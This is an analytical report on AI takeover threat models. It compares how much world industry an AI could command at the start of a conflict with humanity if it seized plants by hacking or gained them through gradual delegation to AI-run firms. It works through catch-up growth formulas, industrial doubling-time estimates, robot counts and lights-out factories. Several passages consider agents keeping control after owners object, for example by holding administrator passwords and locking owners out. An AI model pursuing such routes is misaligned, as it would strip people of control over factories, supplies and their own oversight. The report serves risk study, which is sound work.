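# How much industry an AI would control at the start of a conflict: hacking compared with gradual delegation to AI-run firms

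## The two paths and what it means to control industry

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) uses "AI takeover" only for cases in which AI systems actively seize power over human affairs from humanity. The term excludes a slower process in which people deploy AI so widely that they can no longer understand or shape what happens. To hold power for long, an AI would need electricity, replacement chips, buildings to house them and, eventually, machines that make more machines. On the hacking path, it could get these by breaking into the computers that run other people's equipment. On the delegation path, it could already have them because companies had given AI agents authority over operations, purchasing, staff and investment. The two paths could leave an AI in control of very different amounts of industry when a conflict began.

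### One factory, two situations

A large car factory might have robots in the body shop, people on final assembly and lorries bringing parts all day. In one scenario, an AI hacked the factory's controllers last night. None of the workers has agreed to anything, and most don't know yet. In the other, the owners have let AI agents schedule production, buy parts and direct staff for years, and the managers approve what the agents propose, mostly without reading it closely. The building, robots and stock are the same in both. If a conflict between the AI and humanity starts at six in the morning, what could the AI make there by evening in each scenario?

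An AI that hacked a car plant could perhaps make some cars. The robots would weld the bodies that people and conveyors bring them, and the plant has a few hours' worth of parts on site. Making anything else would take different tooling and parts, which the AI would have no time to get. At some point a supervisor would notice that the line was ignoring instructions, and the managers would cut the power and send everyone home.

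In the delegated plant, the AI could make a normal day's cars and, if nobody objected, do the same the next day, using steel that its agents had ordered the month before. Agents that had chosen the tooling and suppliers for years might also have prepared the plant to make something else. But the final assembly workers could still walk out, and the owners could still ask the bank to stop the plant's payments.

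Owners have already faced something like the first situation. At the end of August 2025, intruders got into the computer systems of the British car maker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR). JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) says the company shut down its own systems in response. The Record's *Jaguar Land Rover ‘severely disrupted’ by cybersecurity incident* reports that an early-morning email told staff at the Halewood plant not to come to work. The British factories then stood still for five weeks, and The Independent's *Experts say Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack may be costliest* puts the cost to the country at £1.9 billion. JLR's British plants normally build around 1,000 cars a day, according to Hallam's *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date* (2025), so about 25,000 cars went unbuilt, assuming a five-day week. The case is decent evidence of how quickly owners will shut down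 their own systems after an intrusion, but it doesn't test whether an intruder could run a production line, because these intruders may never have wanted to build cars.

### Terms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as software, payments and messages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the abilities this requires, including making and carrying out plans, delegating tasks and reaching goals despite obstacles. An AI-run firm is a company in which agents make most of the operating and management decisions, whether or not humans own it or work in it.

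The second factory above belongs to such a firm, and it is a projection. Siemens' *Bringing AI to the physical world* describes one effort to develop such a factory. The German engineering company and the chip designer NVIDIA plan "fully AI-powered" factories and have been testing applications in live production at a plant in Erlangen. *«Окончательное решение остается за человеком»* ("The final decision stays with the human"), published in the newspaper Kommersant (Леви, 2026), described the fully autonomous factory as still a goal.

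Operational technology means the computers, controllers and networks that monitor and move physical equipment in plants and utilities. An intruder has to reach these systems to move a robot arm, but not to read the company's email. The *operational technology* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, also includes building management, fire control and the mechanisms that control physical access, so an intruder might gain control of the doors as well as the robots.

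The starting base is the share of world productive capacity that an AI can direct against human wishes when open conflict begins. It is measured as a share because people would control the rest. It excludes plants that the AI can only wreck, and it includes plants that the AI runs by permission only to the extent that the AI would still control them after the permission ended.

The two paths roughly match a distinction in the *International AI Safety Report* between active loss of control, where AI systems undermine human oversight, and passive loss of control, where people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens. The match is only rough because the delegation path has a passive build-up but ends in an active conflict, so it can still lead to a takeover in Bales's sense. Research on what AI systems can do and are inclined to do covers only part of this subject. *Assessing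 the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence. It excluded passive and delegated routes, for which the evidence has to come largely from how companies and factories work.

### Giving orders and having them obeyed

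An AI has nominal control when it gives the orders only because the owners let it, as in the delegated factory. It has effective control when people and machines carry out its orders even if the owners object. An AI that takes over by hacking never has the owners' consent, so any control it has is effective control, which may be temporary.

In economics, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) draws a similar distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which it describes as effective control over decisions. But a subordinate with real authority in that sense has only nominal control in the sense used here, because the boss can overrule the subordinate at any time. The boss often chooses not to because she knows too little to make a better decision.

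Their model makes this exact. The boss learns enough to judge the options with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. An informed boss picks her own favourite option, worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves the subordinate's favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. Here α, a number above 0 and at most 1, measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

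EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of informing herself. The subordinate's choice prevails in a fraction (1 − E)e of cases. Take a plant manager who properly examines one proposal in ten, and agents that have a good one ready 95% of the time. The agents then decide about 86% of what happens in the plant. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgent deadlines strengthen a subordinate's hand, and a factory has plenty of both.

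But approving proposals unread makes sense for the boss only while α is above zero. If the owners come to believe that the agents are working against them, their best response is to approve nothing, and the 86% could disappear within hours. If an AI still controlled the plant after that, it would be for a reason outside the model. Perhaps nobody else remembers how to run the line, or perhaps the agents hold the administrator passwords and have locked the owners out. In the second case, years of delegation will have given the agents access they would otherwise have had to gain by hacking.

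Being able to stop a factory is also different from being able to direct it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "direct, modify, or shut down a model". Someone can easily have one of these abilities over a factory without having the others. JLR lost the ability to make cars for five weeks and nobody else acquired it, which fits the more general point in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. It is unclear whether the intruders even did much to the machines. ITPro's *Former NCSC head says the Jaguar Land Rover attack* notes that the cost estimate could rise if operational technology turned out to be significantly affected.

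Stopping a factory is easier than directing it, because a factory needs many things to run and losing any essential one is enough to stop it. An AI could stop human factories this way, and the damage might matter a good deal in a conflict, but it would not add to the industry the AI controls at the start. People could stop the AI's factories in the same way.

### What a factory needs besides its machines

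Industrial production depends on power, materials, spare parts, maintenance, skilled workers, transport and money. Car makers had trouble with several of these in the autumn of 2026 without anyone attacking them, even though the owners had every reason and every legal means to keep production going. Yang (2026) reported in *Stellantis warns chip shortages could disrupt Fiat production in Italy* that a shortage of components for engine control units significantly disrupted production of several Fiat models in Italy. The plant that makes the engines might also have to slow down because the assembly plants could not use them, according to tv3.lt's *Automobilių gamintojams*. In September Ford shut its Dearborn truck plant in Michigan for several days over undisclosed supply problems and put nearly 3,500 employees on forced leave, according to Fakti.bg's *Ford halts production of its best-selling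 model* (2026).

Maintenance is a steadier drain. NVIDIA (2026) cites a Siemens estimate that unplanned downtime costs an average large plant in the sectors surveyed $253 million a year, even though those plants presumably have technicians on the job. People also tend to overlook the flow of money until it stops. Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'* reports that during the JLR stoppage, suppliers warned that many of them faced collapse, and the British government backed a £1.5 billion loan guarantee to keep them afloat.

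The table sets out what an AI would probably have of each input on the first day.

| Input | Hacking path | Delegation path |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The existing supply, until the owner or the utility cuts it | The same supply, perhaps with backup generation that the agents bought earlier |
| Materials | Stock on site and deliveries already on the road | Stock, standing orders and suppliers used to the agents' instructions |
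| Spare parts | Whatever is in the storeroom | A storeroom the agents filled, and the right to order more |
| Maintenance | Almost none once the technicians leave | Service records, schedules and technicians who take the agents' work orders |
| Skilled workers | Only those it can deceive for a while | A full staff, free to refuse |
| Transport | Little, unless the AI hacks the hauliers too | Freight contracts and bookings |
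| Money | What it can steal | Budgets, credit and sales revenue |

Delegation gives an AI control of much more industry than hacking does because arranging these inputs is the agents' job. IBM's *How agentic AI in manufacturing drives transformation*, a vendor's description, says agents balance capacity, labour and materials and schedule maintenance. Today's agents deal more with the inputs than with the machines. TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment* says they help work out which technician to assign or which part a job requires, while conventional automation runs the equipment. It also says use of the agents in production remains limited. A hacker who reached the controllers would command the robots but have no one to keep them supplied.

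Most of the right-hand column, though, depends on the cooperation of the utility, the bank and the workers, who might withdraw it even if the owners did nothing. Only a self-sufficient AI, with enough physical infrastructure to maintain and copy itself without human labour, could ignore all of them.

### The claim in four premises

This report tests the claim that how much industry an AI controls at the start of a conflict, and so the conflict's likely course, depends heavily on whether one assumes it gained control by hacking or by gradual delegation. The claim requires four premises.

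1. The size of the starting base affects how the conflict goes.
2. Hacking yields a small usable base.
3. Delegation yields a large one.
4. Enough of the delegated base stays under the AI's control when people object.

Some well-known arguments do not assume that an AI's starting industrial base matters. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* points out that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily, by a wide variety of routes. An AI that strong might win from almost any starting base. A small base would also matter less if AI-directed industry could grow very fast.

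The second and third premises match a contrast that the researcher Carl Shulman drew in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a conversation with the podcaster Patel. He said that an AI that moves early would favour means that need knowledge more than equipment, while one that waits could take over robots and factories that people had built by then. Both premises are about quantities, and both could turn out false. For example, if few machines can run without people, delegation may not give an AI control of much industry either.

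The fourth premise is the easiest to overlook because the second and third seem to settle the matter. But those two can lead readers to compare the paths unfairly. Hacking goes against the owners' wishes from the start, so any estimate of how much industry a hacker could use already accounts for resistance. People usually picture delegation, however, by counting the factories that AI agents run while nobody is resisting.

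To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose hacking would give an AI usable control of 3% of world industrial capacity, and AI-run firms operate 30%. If only a tenth of the delegated capacity keeps obeying the AI after the owners object, both paths give the AI the same amount of industry at the start of a conflict. If half keeps obeying, delegation gives it five times as much as hacking.

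## How the size of the starting base affects the outcome

If the AI kept control of half the delegated capacity in that example, it would start the conflict with 15% of world industry, compared with 3% from hacking. But an industrial base that can build more of itself might make up a fivefold difference, given time. How much the starting base matters therefore depends on how fast it can grow and how long the conflict lasts.

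### The time an AI needs to catch up

Suppose an AI starts with a share s of world industrial capacity and people hold the rest. The AI's base doubles every T years, and human industry stays the same size. After t years the AI has s × 2^(t/T), while people still have 1 − s. The two are equal when 2^(t/T) = (1 − s)/s, so the AI catches up after

t = T × log2((1 − s)/s).

The number of doublings an AI needs to match the rest of industry is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of their sizes. If the AI starts with 1% of industry, the rest is 99 times larger, so the AI needs 6.6 doublings to match it.

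If human industry also grows, doubling every S years, the AI gains only the difference between the two rates:

t = log2((1 − s)/s) / (1/T − 1/S).

If the AI's industry doubles every year (T = 1) and people's industry doubles every two years (S = 2), the AI gains half a doubling on people each year. Every catch-up time is then twice as long as it would be if people's industry didn't grow.

| AI's starting share | Years to catch up, human industry flat (T = 1) | Years to catch up, human industry doubling every two years (T = 1, S = 2) |
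|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 3% | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 15% | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 2.4 |

An AI that starts with 10% of industry has a hundred times as much as one that starts with 0.1%, and catches up about seven years sooner. In the invented example, the AI catches up two and a half years sooner through delegation than through hacking.

Human growth at its recent pace would lengthen the catch-up time by only about 3%, based on the recent doubling time of roughly 30 years for national output that Davidson gives in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). For human industry to double every two years, people would need their own automated factories, run by AI systems that still obeyed them. Small differences in growth rate would then greatly affect the catch-up time. If the AI's industry doubles every year and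 human industry every 1.25 years, catching up takes five times as long as it would if human industry didn't grow. If human industry doubles at least as fast as the AI's, an AI that starts with less than half of all industry never catches up.

The formula also shows how much either side gains by attacking the other's industry. If people destroy 90% of the AI's base, they set it back by log2(10), or about 3.3 doublings, whatever size it had reached. If the AI sabotages half of human capacity, it needs one fewer doubling, but its own base doesn't grow. Taking over the same factories and running them would help it far more. An AI that started with 1% of industry and gained working control of half the rest would be ahead at once.

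Slowing an opponent's growth can help a side more than destroying its capacity. If the AI's industry doubles every year and human industry doubles every two years (T = 1, S = 2), an AI that starts with 1% of industry needs 13.3 years to catch up with human industry. Halving human capacity would save it two years, while stopping human industry from growing would save it 6.6. People could prevent the AI from ever catching up by stretching its doubling time to two years, because both sides would then grow at the same rate.

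### Where estimates of the doubling time come from

Nobody has observed T, because no fully automated industrial base exists. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates it from data on American industry. Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI could do all the work people do, that robots and computers would replace every worker, and that production would otherwise use the methods of 2017.

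The method, input-output analysis, starts from a table of what each industry uses to make its products. The US government compiles it by asking businesses what they buy and from whom, then adding up the answers by industry. The entry for aluminium smelting, for instance, gives the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The 2017 tables cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the buildings and equipment each one holds. The method has produced at least one accurate forecast. In 1945 its inventor, Wassily Leontief, projected American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

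An economy with a single product is enough to show how a growth rate comes out of such a table. Say that making $1 of machines a year uses up 50 cents' worth of machines in inputs and repairs, and takes 80 cents' worth of machines on the factory floor. If the owners put the other 50 cents back into the factory, capacity grows at a rate of 0.5/0.8, or about 63% a year, and doubles in 1.1 years. (These figures are invented, but they land close to Binder's.)

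With hundreds of industries, the outputs also have to come in the right proportions, since spare steel is no help to a factory that is short of motors. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything. It is the largest g that satisfies

x = Ax + Dx + gKx.

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. Ax is what the industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gKx is the new equipment they need to grow at rate g. Nothing goes to consumers or trade. The solution gives the growth rate and the mix of industries that can sustain it, and the doubling time is ln(2)/g.

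Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), examines the assumptions one at a time, using 398 of the industries. In the central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and one computer server can replace over a hundred workers.

| Assumptions | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|
| Free labour, plants running as they do now | 1.1 |
| Robots and computing at central cost | 1.2 |
| Robots and computing at ten times that cost | 2.1 |
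| Central cost, plants running around the clock | 0.9 |
| The same, with dearer mining and energy and with construction delays | 1.2 |
| The same, with part of the output going to consumers | 2.2 |

Data for other rich countries give similar results, from about 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany. These figures are far below today's 30 years mostly because they assume more reinvestment. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and extra factories would be of little use without workers to staff them. An economy that could manufacture its workers would have a reason to reinvest far more of its output.

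All of this assumes full automation. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that the analyses show such growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, and Binder mostly concedes it, accepting that economists who expect slow growth may turn out to be right, but only because full automation doesn't happen.

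The yearly figure also describes an economy that already has the best mix of industries. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the move from today's economy, which has almost no autonomous robots and makes few of the machines needed to build them. In the model, a planner shifts investment among 71 sectors while holding consumption at its present level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts low. Utilities, which Binder treats as the best single proxy for the size of the economy, take 4.3 years to double if plants run as they do now and 2.4 years if they run around the clock. With realistic construction delays, the faster figure rises to about four years. The second doubling takes roughly half as long as the first. If an AI's base resembled today's economy, with a first doubling of four years, a second of two and later ones of one year, every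 figure in the flat-human-industry column above would rise by three or four years.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar doubling time by two rougher methods. The first is to estimate how quickly physical capital produces its own value. In 2022, American manufacturing produced value equal to a little under half that of its physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. This calculation leaves out the cost of labour, but they think running factories day and night would more than make up for that. They also expect better management by AI to make growth two to four times faster, which brings the estimate to a year or less.

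Davidson and Hadshar base their other estimate on how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the pace would produce about $240,000 worth of labour a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today covers only the use of an existing factory. A robot population that doubled every few months would need new factories, built faster than anyone builds them now. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then shorten it to about one year because AI would do the design and management cheaply.

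This is, by its own description, a rough research note, and its appendix at one point puts initial doubling times at "a few years". The agreement with Binder is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Binder was one of the two people who suggested the note's first route.

They expect a one-off gain from people working under AI direction before robots take over physical work. More productive workers would roughly double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again, for a total of about ten times. An AI would have to double its industry 3.3 times to gain as much by building. It could get this gain almost only through delegation, because the workers have to cooperate. The workers could end the gain by walking out, and firms whose AI still obeyed people could get the same gain.

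### Bases with missing industries

Von Neumann's growth rate applies to an economy that contains every industry it needs. A base with robots and machine shops but no steelworks has to get its steel from stock, purchases or theft. Once these sources run out, the base stops growing, however fast its other parts could expand. Its doubling time then depends on how long the AI would take to build a steelworks, which might be a long time because building one requires steel.

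Even a complete base may have the wrong proportions for fast growth. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, construction accounts for about 20% of output and machinery for 17%, compared with 5% and 1% in the US today. An AI that ran many breweries would have a sizeable share of world capacity, but little of it would help the AI grow. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* suggests weighting capital by its usefulness for future growth, which is probably the better way to measure s here.

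Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter of the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, lists the parts of a complete industrial base for an AI: mines for high-purity quartz, plants that turn the quartz into silicon wafers, lithography machines to etch the chips, buildings to hold them, power stations, and robots to build and repair it all. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, debate how soon such a base could run without people. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to be possible within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years.

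Lee guesses that an AI-run society would need tens of millions of people to do small jobs in scattered places. A robot may do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be there to do the rest, and the same goes for logging and for work in crawl spaces and on telephone poles. Lee also argues that nobody has written down some of the necessary knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra answers that chip production is so profitable that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by reading and by trial and error.

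If Cotra is right about how AI would pick up the knowledge, it matters a great deal whether AI gains control of industry through gradual delegation or hacking. Agents that had run a chip plant for years would have seen its machines fail in hundreds of ways, while an AI that had just hacked in would have the machines and perhaps the manuals, but not that experience.

Some of the standard replies to worries about bottlenecks also assume that people cooperate. Binder argues that a few tasks that resist automation would not hold growth back for long. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is a good argument for a peaceful economy, but in a conflict the freed workers would be on the other side, and production could halt because nobody was doing the remaining task.

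In the transition model, growth also depends only weakly on the size of the starting base. In a simplified version, investors divert a fixed fraction of GDP into a fully automated sector that then builds more of itself. Total output doubles in about five years if they divert 13% of GDP, and in about twelve if they divert 0.1%, which is 130 times less. But the rest of the economy keeps supplying the automated sector with goods and services throughout, and an AI that had seized 0.1% of world industry by force could not count on those supplies.

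Davidson considers the objection that no country is self-sufficient, and imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that began with more than half of world output would still be ahead, and it could avoid most of the shock by reducing its dependence on trade gradually. An AI that began with a few percent would not have that lead. If it ran firms with their owners' consent, it might spend years buying suppliers or building its own, whereas an AI that took control by hacking would face the loss of trade immediately.

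Chips may be the hardest gap to fill. In the comments under the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that advanced chip production could plausibly be the main bottleneck, given its complexity and long lead times, but thought it unlikely to prevent fairly fast growth. Binder replied that chips are a small fraction of the capital a growing economy needs, and that more investment could compensate for the delays, but had not looked at the sector in detail. A stockpile would help an AI only briefly, because getting through three doublings without making chips would require starting with eight times as many as it was using.

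Missing industries could affect the catch-up time more than the starting share does. Suppose the hacked base, with its 3%, has gaps that stretch its doubling time to three years, while the delegated base, with 15%, is nearly complete and doubles every year. If human industry doesn't grow, the hacked base needs 15 years to catch up and the delegated base needs 2.5. If both bases doubled every year, the difference would be only 2.5 years, so the missing industries account for the other ten. If human industry doubled every two years, the hacked base would never catch up.

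T might also depend directly on s. Davidson thinks growth would probably accelerate as an automated economy got bigger, because more output pays for more labour, which produces more output. In his simple equation, each side's growth rate is proportional to its own output. A side with 70% of world industry would then grow more than twice as fast as a side with 30%, and the smaller side would keep falling further behind unless it had some other advantage. In that case, the formula with a fixed T would understate how much the starting base matters. Davidson holds this view tentatively, mainly because the side that is behind can copy the leader's technology.

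### Very fast growth and very short conflicts

If industry could double in weeks, the starting base would matter much less. An AI that started with 0.1% of industry instead of 30% would need 8.7 more doublings, which would take nearly nine years at one doubling a year and two months at one a week.

Some of the same researchers think speeds of this order are eventually possible. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* cuts the doubling time to four to eight months without any new technology, by leaving out offices, building cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and bringing back older production methods that used more labour and less equipment. The fourth part designs a solar power system that has to last only a year and could double in ten days to a month. But the slowest industry limits the whole economy, and Binder thinks robots and chips might double more slowly than power. Davidson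 and Hadshar point to fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, and rats, whose populations can double in about six weeks. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doublings in *When will AI transform the physical world?*

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls the biological comparison weak evidence on its own and identifies only one public engineering analysis of this type, Binder's solar design. Fruit flies, unlike an industrial economy, don't have to make parts such as ball bearings. For now, weekly doublings of a whole industrial economy are more an upper limit that nobody has ruled out than a forecast.

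Even if very fast doublings are possible, they would probably come late. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, and the doubling time starts at one year, an AI that began with 0.1% of industry would catch up with human industry in 5.4 years, assuming human industry stayed the same size. An AI that began with 1% would take 4.7 years, one with 10% would take 3.1 and one with 30% would take 1.2. Acceleration shrinks the gap between the two smallest bases to 0.7 years, but the AI with 30% is about three and a half years ahead of the one with 1%, because the slow doublings come first.

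The exception would be an AI that invented much faster production methods before it controlled much industry. Davidson considers such a case, in which a company has $1 trillion of physical capital and the rest of the world has $400 trillion. The company would have to double its capital every month to get ahead within nine months. Davidson would bet against that happening immediately after AI matches human workers, though he later added that it becomes more plausible if AI has first improved its own software very rapidly. The calculation does not account for possible military intervention against the company.

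The formula also has the opposite problem, because armies might end the conflict before anything has doubled. JLR's managers shut down their own systems as soon as they found intruders in them, and a struggle over who runs the factories could last only days or weeks. The commenter who thinks a small country with a long enough lead in AI could outgrow the world says this holds only if nobody attacks it or imposes a very strong blockade. An AI in open conflict with humanity would be unlikely to meet either condition.

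The size of the starting base matters more in a short conflict, because the AI has no time to make up for a small base by growing. Other things being equal, an AI with 15% of world industry can make five times as many drones in the first month as an AI with 3%, and can lose five times as many factories before it has none left.

A harder objection is that an AI may not need to match human industry at all. Planned Obsolescence acknowledges that AI systems might take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. Much better weapons could also make up for fewer factories. On the other hand, matching human industry could be too little. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that a country might need twice its rival's output to gain the 30-year technological lead that would make it militarily dominant.

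If the AI needs r times human capacity, the catch-up time becomes T × log2(r(1 − s)/s), which adds log2(r) doublings to every case (a negative number if r is below 1). The gap in catch-up time between the two paths stays the same unless one of the bases is large enough at the start. If a tenth of human capacity were sufficient, an AI that kept 15% of world industry would have enough on the first day. One with 3% would need another 1.7 doublings, or about 20 months at one doubling a year, and people could bomb its factories during that time.

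## What machinery can run without people today

A real estimate to replace the invented 3% and 15% has to start with the machines that software can direct, because the rest of industry needs people to run it, however the AI gained control.

### Arms bolted to the floor

Factories had about 5 million industrial robots in operation at the end of 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend* (2026) gives the federation's count as almost 5.1 million, with 603,000 installed during the year. China installed 59% of the new robots. The federation expects installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

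The stock of factory robots grew by 9% in 2025. At that rate it doubles in about eight years, while Binder's fully automated economy would double in about one. The stock rose by roughly 420,000 while factories installed 603,000, so about 180,000 old robots must have left service. An AI that seized robots and couldn't replace them would therefore lose around 4% a year to wear, even if people didn't interfere.

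According to its *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing to Explore New Pathways*, the federation follows the international standard, which defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator". The arm is multipurpose when it leaves the maker, but in a car plant it is set up for one job. It stands behind a fence with a welding gun on its wrist and repeats one set of motions on each body that the conveyor brings. New software can make it weld in different places, but for a different job someone has to fit another tool and build a fixture to hold the new part.

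A small minority of robots can work out their own motions. The Japanese robot maker FANUC shipped more than 1,000 robots for such uses in the months after a December 2025 trade show, according to FANUC America's *FANUC Accelerates Physical AI Through Collaboration with Google* (2026). Its competitor Yaskawa has a factory, in full operation since July 2026, where robots that plan from broad instructions assemble more robots of the same kind. Fukuoka Now's *Yaskawa uses AI robots to build AI robots* (2026) reports that letting the robots retry raised their success rate at fastening screws from 99% to more than 99.9%. This matters a lot if nobody is there to help, because a robot that drives a screw every ten seconds would get stuck about every 17 minutes at 99% and about every three hours at 99.9%.

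### Machines that can move to another job

An AI could reassign a mobile robot much more easily. Suppliers sold 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, according to the federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The true number is probably higher, because the figure covers only the 238 suppliers sampled. Software can send one of these robots to a different aisle or, once the robot has a map, to a different building. But these robots only carry things, so they would be nearly useless to an AI that didn't already have a working factory.

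The same goes for driverless vehicles, which are also fewer. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, said in November 2025 that it had about 2,500 cars. The data firm GlobalData counted roughly 2,000 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines in July 2024. Both fleets have probably grown a good deal since. A robotaxi can go anywhere its maker has mapped, but people still clean and repair it. A haul truck carries 200 tonnes or more of rock along the roads of one mine, and it mostly depends on people to run the excavators that load it. Haul trucks would still be more useful than robotaxis to an AI that wants to expand its industry, because new machines need ore.

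Humanoid robots could in principle do almost any job a person does with two hands, including building machines. Market researchers disagree on how many there are. For 2025, TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) gives about 13,000, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives 16,000, and CGTN (2026) reports the research firm IDC's estimate of 18,000. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000, but it left out robots shorter than 140 cm.

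Estimates of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026 are even further apart. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives 19,100 worldwide, and Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000. According to a Chinese industry report described by Tao and Zhang (2026) in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, the total was over 40,000 for China alone. By the end of September, Counterpoint's total for the year had passed 38,000, according to IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Adding Counterpoint's figure for 2025 gives about 54,000 humanoids in 21 months, or about 1% of the number of industrial robots.

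Few of these robots do factory work. Counterpoint Research found that in the first half of 2026, over 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. That is about 4,000 robots. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70%, but it may have counted robots that greet customers in shops as commercial. Counterpoint's lower figure seems more likely, since IDC (2026) also found that more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. In December, IT Home quoted a Counterpoint analyst as saying that factory and warehouse uses were still at the proof-of-concept stage.

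The International Federation of Robotics notes that many humanoids also depend on a person operating them remotely. An AI that took over one of these would have to supply the operator's skill. Retraining also takes time. When the Chinese maker AgiBot put its robots into a factory, the first workstation took about four months to go live and copies of it took one to two weeks, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). A more capable AI might shorten the four months, but at the present pace, an AI that seized a thousand humanoids could quickly put them to work only on jobs they were already trained to do.

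### Factories that run in the dark

FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* claims unmanned operation for "long hours, including nights and weekends", and only in the factories that machine parts. A weekend, from Friday evening to Monday morning, is about 60 hours. The company's claim is more modest than a much-repeated description from the early 2000s, in which robots at its headquarters plant build other robots with the lights off for up to 30 days at a time.

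FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes such a factory at another site, where FANUC makes robot components. A robot with a camera picks a rough metal part out of a bin, and driverless carts carry the parts between processes. The machining happens in 13 systems of cells, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots that load them. If a camera fails to find a part, the system tries again without stopping. FANUC considers small stoppages the key problem. A cell that jams at night may stand idle until someone arrives.

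Loading, usually the first job people cite as a reason for keeping staff, is largely solved for rigid metal parts. Changeovers are partly solved. In FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory*, which combined two older factories in June 2024, machines swap the jaws that grip parts in the lathes and top up the cutting fluid. Quality control is further behind. Robots feed the measuring machines at Tsukuba, but FANUC lists visual inspection and checking screws among the processes still difficult to automate.

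Whether assembly still involves people depends on the product. FANUC makes servo amplifiers, which power the motors in robots and machine tools, and robots assemble them, from mounting the circuit boards to the final test. Workers and robots together assemble the heavy parts of the company's moulding and wire-cutting machines.

Repair shows the least sign of automation. GE's *More robots, more jobs* describes a 2014 visit to FANUC's Mount Fuji site, where a crowd of visitors stared at the only worker in sight, who seemed to be carrying cleaning or lubricating equipment. The site then had 2,700 robots in 20 factories. FANUC has since automated some upkeep, such as cleaning the dies in its sheet metal factory, but nothing in its descriptions suggests that robots repair one another.

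FANUC's sheet metal factory may be the best guide to how close a factory can currently get to running without people. It opened in 2000 as the company's first attempt at full automation. FANUC added two buildings, using what it had learned from the earlier ones, and then renewed the original. FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* gives the current goal as "operating compact equipment for long hours with minimal staff". FANUC makes its own robots and has worked on full automation for a quarter of a century, so if it still aims for minimal staff rather than none, other companies are unlikely to be running factories with no staff.

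FANUC's plants would still be among the most valuable in the world to an AI trying to expand, because they make motors, controllers, machine tools and robots. Most robots elsewhere help make cars, electronics or food. But FANUC's list of factories includes no steelworks or chip plant, so the company alone would be an incomplete industrial base.

### A chemical plant under AI control

Chemical plants need far fewer workers than factories, because pumps and pipes move the materials, but someone still has to watch and adjust the process. In January and February 2022, an AI system from the Japanese control-equipment maker Yokogawa did this for 35 days straight at a plant owned by the materials company JSR.

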